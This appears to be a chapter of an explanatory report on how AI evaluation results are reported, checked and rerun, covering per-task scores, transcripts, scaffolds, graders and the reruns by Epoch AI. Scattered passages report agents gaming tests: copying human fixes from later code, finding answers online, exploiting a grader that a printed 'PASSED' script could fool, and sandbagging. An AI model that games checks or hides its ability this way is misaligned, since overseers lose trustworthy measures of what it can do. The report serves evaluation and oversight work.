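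The companies also differ in how they reach their conclusions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 stayed below thresholds the company had set in advance on the tests most relevant to its highest risk level. A reader can compare a score with a threshold. Google DeepMind relied on experts' overall judgment, which is harder to check but may reflect evidence that a fixed threshold would miss.

Governments have begun to publish advice as well. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government bodies that also wrote the guide to automated tests. It asks evaluators to disclose at least five things:

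- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to inform
- the method
- the exact model and settings
- the uncertainty and other limits of the results
- any conflict of interest.

The network also wants almost every result to come with a confidence interval. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better.

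The network advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default, but to hold back dangerous data, techniques for defeating safeguards and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. What they share should depend on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments could see more sensitive material, and developers may need the full details of any weakness to fix it. Companies are not required to follow this advice.

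### Length and substance

One objection to such standards is that companies will respond by writing longer reports instead of running better tests. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking narrow questions in STREAM. For example, they ask about the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key and whether anyone reviewed their work, rather than asking in general terms how the developer made its test. When they drafted sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal for standard reports, requires reports to be easy to write and easy to read.

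So a good report needn't be very long. The more serious problem is that a good report can describe a bad test. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can get full credit for an automatic grader that it never compared with human graders, provided it admits this and briefly explains why. The rule is sensible because readers learn about the weakness, but it means that a poor test can outscore a good one if its weaknesses are reported frankly and the good test is described in too little detail.

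Adding up the points makes this worse, because every criterion counts the same. A company could meet 20 of 23 criteria, or 87%, without stating which scores would indicate danger, how it elicited the model's best performance or what would have changed its conclusion. Its report would look excellent, but readers still couldn't judge whether the conclusion was sound.

Readers also can't detect some omissions. For instance, a developer should report problems that came up while human experts were taking the test, but if it doesn't, readers won't know there was anything to report. McCaslin and colleagues admit that such omissions may not affect a report's grade. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) acknowledge that their checklist for academic papers can't assess what authors leave out either. The AAIMES Network supports templates for reports but warns that overly rigid ones could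 encourage gaming. Readers will probably get more from STREAM if they use it as a list of questions to ask about a test and ignore the total score.

### Whether the numbers are true

Even a report that met every criterion could contain false scores, though knowing the method lets readers catch a few of them. With 200 tasks and one attempt at each, a score can be 60% or 60.5% but not 60.3%, so a developer that reported 60.3% would have made a mistake somewhere. But if the model scored 70% and the developer wrote 60%, readers couldn't tell from the report that the score was wrong.

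The Future of Life Institute can't verify what AI companies tell it, so its whole index relies on the assumption that their official reports are truthful. The institute calls this a significant limitation.

Scores can also mislead when nobody has lied. The Chinese company Z.ai described its model GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in capability, and as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding. But on CAISI's own software engineering test, whose questions couldn't have been in the training data, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than both of those models. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on some of the public questions, or CAISI's test may measure different skills. A reader who knew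 exactly how Z.ai ran its tests still couldn't have predicted CAISI's result.

A published method is therefore more useful to readers who already trust the developer. Take the 1,000 models from the earlier example, of which 200 are dangerous, and suppose that developers lie about 10% of the dangerous results they find. If the test misses 60% of dangerous models, a model reported as "below the threshold" has a 14% chance of being dangerous. If the method shows that the test misses only 20%, that chance falls to 6.5%. But if developers lie about half of their dangerous results, the same improvement in the test lowers the chance only from 17% to 13%.

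## What do per-task scores and transcripts show that a total score hides?

Outsiders need the results behind a score to check whether it is right. Suppose the developer in the hacking example publishes a row for each of the 200 tasks. The rows confirm that the model solved 120. But the grader ran on only 50 of the 80 tasks that the developer counted as failures. The software recorded the other 30 as zeros.

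The true score could therefore be anything from 60%, if the model failed all 30, to 75%, if it solved them all. The model solved 120 of the 170 tasks with a verdict, or 70.6%. It would reach the 65% threshold by solving ten of the other 30. The developer added up its results correctly, but they no longer show that the model scored below the threshold.

The skipped tasks may differ from the rest, so it would be a mistake to replace 60% with 70.6%. In the airline customer service test that Liu regraded, the general-purpose agent had a published score of 30%, but only 51% of its conversations had been graded, so it had passed about 59% of those. Grading the rest raised its score to 43%, which means it passed only about 27% of them. If the model's success rate on the 30 skipped hacking tasks were lower by the same proportion, it would have solved nine or ten of them, and its score would be almost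 exactly at the threshold. Someone would have to grade those tasks to find out whether it reached the threshold.

Readers can't tell a skipped task from a failed one in a list of ones and zeros, because both appear as zeros. Each row also has to show whether the grader ran.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Per-task scores also make it easier to tell whether a new model is better than an old one. Suppose the developer's previous model solved 110 of the 200 tasks, ten fewer than the new one, and the grader ran on every task for both. Using only the totals, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 4.9 points. A difference of about one standard error could easily be luck.

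That calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. In fact they attempted the same tasks, and a task that both solved or both failed is no evidence that either is better. Suppose the rows show this pattern:

| | Old model solved | Old model failed |
|---|---|---|
| **New model solved** | 106 | 14 |
| **New model failed** | 4 | 76 |

Only the 18 tasks on which the models differ help show which is better. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to do better on each of these tasks, like a coin toss. The new model did better on 14 and worse on 4. This lead of ten tasks has a standard error of √(14 + 4), or about 4.2 tasks, so the lead is about 2.4 standard errors. Eighteen coin tosses give a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time.

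The same totals could also come from two models that differ on many more tasks. If the new model solved 50 tasks that the old one failed, and the old model solved 40 that the new one failed, the lead would still be ten tasks, but its standard error would be √90, or about 9.5. The lead would then be weak evidence of progress. A reader who knows only the totals, 120 and 110, can't tell which pattern occurred.

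The rows also show which 14 tasks only the new model solved. If most of them involve lateral movement, an official worried about insiders should take the improvement more seriously than a five-point rise suggests.

### The case for publishing every result

The case for releasing such records goes back to *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, Science, 2023). They asked researchers to publish every recorded result for each system on each test item, including full or partial records of what the system did. They cited a 2018 analysis, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full.

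Two examples show how an average can mislead. One system that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8%. An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that knew only the overall result might not have realised it still needed the radiologists.

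An average also depends on which items are in the test. If the face classifier's testers had used only pictures of people with lighter skin, its score would have been much higher without any change in the system. Similarly, a developer could lower its model's hacking score by adding hard tasks that have little to do with the threat. Readers with per-task scores can remove those tasks and recalculate.

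A reader who divides 200 tasks into 20 categories will probably find a striking result in one of them by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important categories in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Researchers seldom release per-task results. Cleaning and documenting the data takes work that earns little credit, and many researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish new findings first. Without these results, everyone else must either accept the reported score or pay to run the test again. Outsiders usually can't rerun a developer's private safety tests at all, so the case for releasing those results is stronger.

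The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing data on each test item by default, in a common format. Every benchmark run already produces this data, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the total. To show that the proposal is practical, the paper's team built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Each entry separately records the original question and the exact input the model received, along with the model's settings.

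An archive of many models' results can reveal bad questions that one model's 200 scores can't. Designers of school exams measure how well each question separates strong students from weak ones, a property they call discrimination. If weak models solve a hacking task more often than strong models do, the answer key may be wrong. If no model has ever solved it, the task may be impossible, like the 16 impossible tasks in the earlier version of the example.

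This approach needs results from many models, but some tests in OpenEval have results from only 11. A developer that keeps its danger test private may have run it on even fewer. It could still publish its earlier models' scores, which would also allow the paired comparison.

### A recalculation from public files

Liu's study of two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and τ²-bench, which tests customer service agents, shows how much an outsider can do with detailed records. HAL publishes encrypted records and a script to decrypt them. Liu opened 138 of HAL's 380 archives for the main analysis and some others to check costs. Liu did the whole study without running an agent or calling a model.

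The general-purpose agent lost marks because of how it ended conversations. The airline test's grader runs only if the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation, such as one that transfers the customer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The general-purpose agent usually sent a closing message and quit before the customer could reply, so the grader ran on only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the specialised agent.

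To grade the rest, Liu extracted the agent's own actions from the logs, replayed them on a copy of the airline's simulated database and applied the test's original rule. As a check, Liu reran the grader on the 1,951 conversations that already had a verdict and got the recorded result every time. After the correction, the 13-point gap between the two agents closed in the pooled results for the nine models that had powered both. But the order changed for only one model, so the general agent still trailed with seven of the nine, mostly by margins too small to distinguish from zero.

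Many of HAL's cost figures were wrong too. Its software logged some model calls at two levels and added both. The reported cost was exactly double the real cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. HAL's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, when the real cost was $74.99. Both are believable prices for 50 tasks, so a reader of the page had no reason to suspect an error.

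Some of the records listed actions that the agent had not taken. The grader carries out the correct solution to each task to work out how the database should look afterward, and the software added the grader's steps to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution. If the same fault occurred in a hacking test, a reader could conclude that a model had carried out an attack that it never attempted.

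Recalculation can also introduce errors. τ²-bench lets people regrade old records with newer software, so that old and new scores stay comparable. One announced update to the grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to joint fifth. In another part of the test, the software misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%, without reporting an error. So when a developer compares a new model's score with last year's, readers need to know whether the same version of the grader produced both.

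Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers found the same three errors in their own records and confirmed this on 7 October. They had also added warnings to the leaderboard that the general agent's airline scores are lower bounds and that nobody has recalculated the costs yet. The published numbers have not changed. As of 3 November, the maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's report about their software.

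Liu posted a correction to the audit in November. Liu's first rule for finding conversations with a verdict had missed 73 of them, because the grader's steps were in the middle of the record instead of at the end. The scripts are public, so anyone can check the new figures.

Recalculating a score, even perfectly, doesn't check whether the test's own rules are sound. According to HAL's page for the original version of the test, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Kirgis and colleagues analysed the logs of agents on this test and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had understated one measure of performance by nearly 50%. That measure counts a task only if the agent solves it on all five attempts. The corrected score of 43% is therefore right under the test's rules, but it may still be a poor estimate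 of the agent's ability.

### What only a transcript can settle

Scores alone can answer some questions about a test. Others require a transcript or at least a note on how each attempt ended.

| Question | Records that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the results add up to the published total? | Per-task scores |
| Did the new model beat the old one on the same tasks? | Per-task scores for both models |
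| Did the grader run on every task? | Per-task scores with a note of whether it ran |
| Is a task impossible or its answer key wrong? | Scores from many models can raise the suspicion; the task and transcripts can confirm it |
| Did the model fail, refuse, or run out of time? | Transcripts, or an accurate note beside each score |
| Did the model solve the task or find the answer somewhere? | Transcripts |

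In a danger test, refusals can hide what a model is able to do. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 6,390 transcripts by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that one model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks. Anyone who saw only the scores would have taken the refusals for lack of skill. An attacker who found a way around them might then have a much more capable model than the score suggested. In the hacking example, if ten of the 50 graded failures were refusals of tasks that the model could have solved, its real ability would be at the threshold.

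Other failures come from the test setup. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some tests, and that a scoring bug in one set of software tasks led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. A transcript can also show that a model was close to succeeding. The UK institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate doesn't show whether the model could solve more tasks with more engineering effort. At the same pass rate, failures caused by a typing mistake at the last step are less reassuring than failures in which the model never found a workable approach.

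Successes can also be misleading. By late 2025, cheating on agent tests was becoming a problem for evaluators (NIST, 2025). NIST describes a case from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real faults in open-source software, all of which developers have already fixed. Users discovered that some agents were looking at later versions of the code, which contained the human solution. An agent got the same score whether it worked out the repair or copied it. The organisers of SWE-bench publish the logs of submissions to its leaderboard, so outsiders could go back and assess how much the loophole had affected the results. NIST gives this as a reason to share transcripts.

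CAISI, part of NIST, looked for similar behaviour in its own tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, it reports three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the solution online and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models it checked, including several versions of Claude. So transcripts can also reassure readers that most successes on a test didn't come from looking up the answers, as far as the reviewers could tell.

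Sometimes the people who submit the agents are at fault. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. Its organisers found that one company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's software. They removed the company from the leaderboard, and it apologised publicly. Another company had given its agent the files that check the answers, but said this was an accident. The organisers now require a transcript for every successful attempt and have an AI judge look for cheating. They plan to publish the judge so that companies can check their own agents' attempts before submitting them.

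Terminal-Bench doesn't ask for transcripts of failed attempts, which makes sense for a leaderboard where everyone wants a high score. Failures matter more in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a developer that hopes for a low score has much more reason to investigate surprising successes than failures. If the developer can publish only some of its transcripts, readers should ask for those of failed attempts first.

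In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 transcripts from 15 agent tests to see whether shortcuts had inflated scores. For each suspicious event, they asked whether the test had made a shortcut available, whether the agent had used it, and whether the agent had received credit as a result. An agent that opens a file of answers but doesn't use them, for example, has not inflated its score. In one task, an agent had to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers. It wrote out the best design, which was already public, and got full marks. The transcript showed no sign that it had searched for a design of its own.

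They found evidence of such shortcuts in 67% of the transcripts from one science test and in 67% of the tasks in another test. Where they could compare an agent's scores with and without the shortcut, the two scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is full marks. They could make this comparison only in some cases, so we can't use it to work out how much shortcuts inflate the average score.

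A model's final answers can be useful even without the rest of the transcript. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took code that several models had written in Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified and asked the software's maintainers to review it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject much of the code that had passed the automatic tests. Kirgis and colleagues put the share at half. The review checked whether code that passes the tests is good enough to use, which recalculating the total score could not show.

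### Using AI to read transcripts

People can't read all of these records. According to Mohl and colleagues, an agent may process 100 million to a billion tokens, or pieces of text, on a single task. Evaluators therefore use AI models to search for problems. CAISI gave its AI reviewers a list of the known ways to cheat on each test and had them score every transcript against it, according to NIST.

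The purpose of a search determines how thorough it has to be. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) puts choosing that purpose before reading any logs. To show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, a reviewer needs only a few clear cases, which people can confirm by hand. Kirgis and colleagues note that the main danger in that kind of search is missing a case. A reviewer who wants to report how often agents cheat must also worry about false alarms.

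Mohl and colleagues tested AI reviewers by comparing them with human graders. The AI reviewers found real faults in five widely used tests, including some that people would have been unlikely to find by reading a random sample. For example, in one test, agents are supposed to run the code from a scientific paper and report what a graph shows, but GPT-5.4 read the graph's labels from the code without running it. On the same test, an agent could lose the mark for describing a line as "light blue" when the answer key said "blue".

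The AI reviewers also made many mistakes. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases where the answer was available to the agent, and correctly cleared 84% of the other transcripts. Suppose the model in the hacking example had access to the answer in ten of its 200 attempts. GPT-5.4 would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 30 other transcripts, so people would have to check 37 flagged transcripts to find the seven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the cases where a tool had failed.

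Transcripts of hacking tests may be especially hard for AI reviewers to judge. On a test of real software vulnerabilities, the reviewers flagged almost every transcript as a possible leak of the answer, probably because the task involves finding information that somebody meant to keep secret. An outsider who searched a developer's hacking transcripts without knowing the test's rules could easily accuse the model of cheating for doing what the testers wanted.

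Mohl and colleagues also calculate how many transcripts a reviewer has to examine. If people notice 80% of faults, they need to check about 75 randomly chosen transcripts and find no faults before they can confidently say that fewer than 5% are faulty. An AI reviewer that notices only half of the faults needs about 120. Developers sometimes publish a handful of examples, which is far too few. If 5% of the transcripts are faulty, people who read ten at random have a 66% chance of finding nothing wrong. That calculation doesn't apply if the developer chose the ten.

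### Records that come from the developer

All these recalculations and searches involved either a public test or an evaluator looking through its own records. None was an outside check of a developer's confidential danger test, and no developer appears to have published the complete transcripts of one. Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a transcript of a successful attack could help someone carry it out, and published tasks can end up in the training data of later models.

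These reasons are much weaker for a table of scores. A row such as "task 17, lateral movement, graded, failed after reaching the time limit" would be of little use to an attacker and doesn't reveal the question. With 200 such rows, outsiders could check the total, look for skipped tasks and refusals, and compare the model with its predecessor. If the table and the published method are accurate, these checks cover many of the errors that Liu and others found in public tests.

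But the developer supplies the table, and outsiders can't tell whether it is accurate. A developer might also leave out or change transcripts, and proving that a log is complete and genuine takes further technical methods. Records can also have gaps that nobody intended. When METR (2026) investigated an incident using over a thousand transcripts, its data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI had also redacted some quantitative details.

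Detailed records make some lies riskier. To report 60% on a 200-task test when its model scored 70%, a developer would have to mark 20 solved tasks as failures. An employee or a court with access to the original logs could then point to 20 specific false statements. If the developer also published transcripts, it would have to fabricate 20 convincing transcripts of failed attempts, though an AI model could probably help with that.

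A developer can also mislead readers without falsifying anything. Suppose its model solves 66% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest result, that result will average about 63.7%, which is below the 65% threshold. Every score and transcript would be genuine, and anyone who recalculated the total would get the published figure.

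## Why can a rerun on the model still disagree with the developer's result?

An outsider who can run the model can check the developer's result without relying on the developer's records. This could help expose a developer that ran its test five times and published only the lowest score, because anyone else's runs would usually score higher.

A rerun can disagree with the developer's result even if the developer reported it honestly. Suppose the developer reports that the model solved 120 of 200 hacking tasks, or 60%. An outsider then gives the model the same tasks and it solves 132, or 66%, which is over the 65% danger threshold. The developer may have misreported its result. But the outsider may also have run a different version of the model, given it better tools or used a more generous grader, or the higher score may be due to chance.

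### Kinds of access

Black-box access lets testers send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and they may be able to train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change everything inside the model.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by combining three things that testers need: model access, information about the model, and time. For each level, the last column below adds a claim about the hacking example that testers with that access could investigate.

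| Level | Model access | Information | Time | A claim to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and the option to turn filters off | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Without safeguards, the model stays below 65% |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training | Substantial, such as a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | It stays below 65% after extra training in hacking |
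| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | It isn't hiding hacking skills |

Ordinary customers are below AL1. They get the released product with its safeguards on, and Charnock and colleagues warn that those safeguards can obscure what the model can do. Request limits can also leave customers with too few results for a reliable score. Customers can prove that a model can do something dangerous by getting it to do it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the safeguards may have stopped it.

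From AL1 upwards, testers also receive confidential information, usually under a contract, so they are no longer strictly outsiders. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

Grey-box access can make scores more precise. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time, a black-box tester who asks once sees only a success or a failure. A tester who can read the model's probabilities sees the 70% directly and needs fewer runs. White-box access helps testers look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. Researchers have used white-box access to look for sandbagging in open models, but Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no external evaluator had tried this on a closed one.

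An outsider with full access to the model still can't rerun a test if the developer keeps the tasks secret. They would have to write similar tasks, and if the score differed, nobody could be sure whether the new tasks were the reason.

### Could six points be luck?

If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the gap between 60% and 66% would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200), or about 4.8 points. The gap would be about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a fifth of the time.

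But both testers used the same 200 tasks, so, as with the old and new models earlier, only the tasks on which the results differ matter. If the model and set-up were also the same, luck can come only from how the model's answers vary between attempts. If the model always solves 100 of the tasks, never solves 60, and has an even chance on each of the other 40, it will solve 120 on average. Two runs can differ only on those 40 tasks, and will typically differ on about 20 of them. The gap between the runs' totals then has a standard error of √20, or about 4.5 tasks. A gap of 12 tasks is 2.7 standard errors, and luck would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time.

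If the developer published its per-task scores, the outsider can count the tasks on which the runs differ. If it published only the total, the outsider can repeat the test to see how much the score varies. If five runs average 132 solved tasks and typically vary by only about three, a result of 120 from the same set-up would be very surprising.

Scores vary more on small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an exact repeat of a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 15 customer service tasks for a shop. The model scored 73% the first time and 87% the second, a difference of two tasks, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Changing the scaffold changed the scores of models in the same experiment by at most four tasks.

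A gap too large for luck shows that the two tests differed in some way. It doesn't show how.

### A different model, or the same one with safeguards

The outsider may not have run the same model that the developer tested. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, describes how OpenAI changed several scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it. On the company's version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it might change the score back, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. A customer who reran the test could have got about half the published score without anyone making a mistake.

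An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. A few points can matter a lot when a score is near a threshold or as low as 5.5%.

Safeguards usually lower an outsider's score. Suppose the public version of the model in the hacking example refuses 30 of the 200 tasks, including 18 that it could have solved. Its score falls from 60% to 51%, which might make it look as if the developer had overstated the danger. An outsider who counts the refusals can report that the model's score without safeguards could be anything from 51% to 66%.

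Refusals also affect tests unrelated to danger. The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, say that the remaining errors in version 4.0 are mostly refusals and answers over the length limit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to say how many results were compromised by refusals.

### Prompts, scaffolds and computing power

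On simple tests, the wording of the prompt now seems to matter little. Epoch AI found that popular testing programs each used their own instructions and randomness setting for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. It tried several combinations of instructions and settings on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has released. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences weren't statistically significant.

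The scaffold can affect scores much more. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs.

An even larger gap appeared in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test where models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second scaffold with its reasoning effort set to "none". Many news stories, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our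 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the older model did far better with the same two features.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. In one of its examples from public leaderboards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small set of software repairs with one scaffold and 34% with another. Such gaps may not always come from the scaffold, because Liu traced a 13-point gap between two scaffolds on another of the same project's tests to the grader.

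A more controlled experiment found much smaller effects from the scaffold (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). It ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds each. The scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in which attempts succeeded, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%.

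These results don't necessarily conflict. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little. Inkling, the weakest of the three, changed the most, which fits Epoch AI's view that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, with wide margins of error. So no standard correction for the scaffold would work on every test.

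In a danger test, the higher of two valid scores usually deserves more attention. If the outsider's better scaffold raised the hacking score to 66% without cheating or luck, the model can reach the threshold, and the developer's 60% was an underestimate. OpenAI makes a similar point in its playbook, citing a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated networks. Raising the limit on the text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. An outsider with a small budget could therefore repeat the developer's exact prompts and still get a falsely reassuring score.

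The score can also depend on the computers that run the test. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, changing only the memory and processing power available for each task. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Under strict limits, the system shut down some attempts after a brief jump in memory use. Generous limits also let the model run heavier software. Anthropic notes that dedicating hardware to a test is easier for developers than for outsiders.

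### Hosts and graders

Outsiders often reach open-weight models through hosting companies, which run the models on their own machines. Epoch AI gave several such models the same questions through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones, and others rejected requests because there were too many. Requests that reached Amazon's service through an intermediary lost the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

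Epoch AI calls the host the biggest source of variation, although it says the same about scaffolds in the same article. Part of the effect comes from Epoch's choice to mark a question wrong if the host failed to answer after repeated attempts, which it doesn't normally do when it publishes scores. But an outsider who didn't notice the errors would have done the same by accident. The interface between software and a model can also matter. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer service test between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

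Grading can change a result even when the model's work stays the same. METR estimates the length of tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. OpenAI's playbook reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successes and disqualified those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

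Dan and colleagues found that the grader in the original version of their test could wrongly pass or wrongly fail an agent. It ran on the same machine that the agent had just used, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks. It also failed 44 attempts by two models because it couldn't load its own files over ones that the agents had edited. The new version copies the agent's changes to a clean machine and grades them there.

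Testers may also leave out different tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says the group uses only the 484 that run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI expects its own omissions to have little effect. Two reruns by the same outsider can also disagree. After Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test machines and token limits in February 2026, models' scores rose significantly.

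### Eight matches and a mismatch

Despite these sources of variation, reruns sometimes closely match developers' results. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published scores of one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
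| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference across the seven was about one point. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the largest was one standard error.

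The comparison could have missed small exaggerations. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a difference had to be about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Comparing the results question by question would have been more sensitive, since everyone used the same 198 questions.

GPQA Diamond is also a public test that anyone can rerun, so these matches are weak evidence about private danger tests, where developers are much less likely to be caught misreporting. A match on one public test doesn't show that a company's other public scores are accurate, either. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA Diamond score matched, despite Yann LeCun's admission about Llama 4's results.

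The best-known mismatch involves OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, the company's research chief, Mark Chen, said that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, when every model on the market scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, published its own results on 18 April and found a score of about 10%. The test has nearly 300 problems, so luck can't explain a gap of 15 points.

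BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that Epoch AI's lower score didn't mean OpenAI had lied. Chen had said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used an unusual amount of computing power on each problem. The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI had also used a newer version of the test, probably with a different set-up.

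The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, had tested an earlier version in December, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) states that OpenAI confirmed the two were different models. The earlier model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with limited computing power and 88% with much more. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of 100 tasks, too few for a reliable score.

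Outsiders can't work out how much of the FrontierMath gap came from the model, the computing power or the choice of problems. To do that, they would have to change one of these at a time, but OpenAI never sold the December model.

If FrontierMath had been a danger test, announcing the stronger model's score would have been the cautious choice. If a developer instead tested a weaker model than it sold, the published score would understate what the sold model can do, and outsiders could discover this only by running the test. Very few people can run FrontierMath, because most of its problems are private, but Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see all of them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI holds back.

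### Permission, money and moving targets

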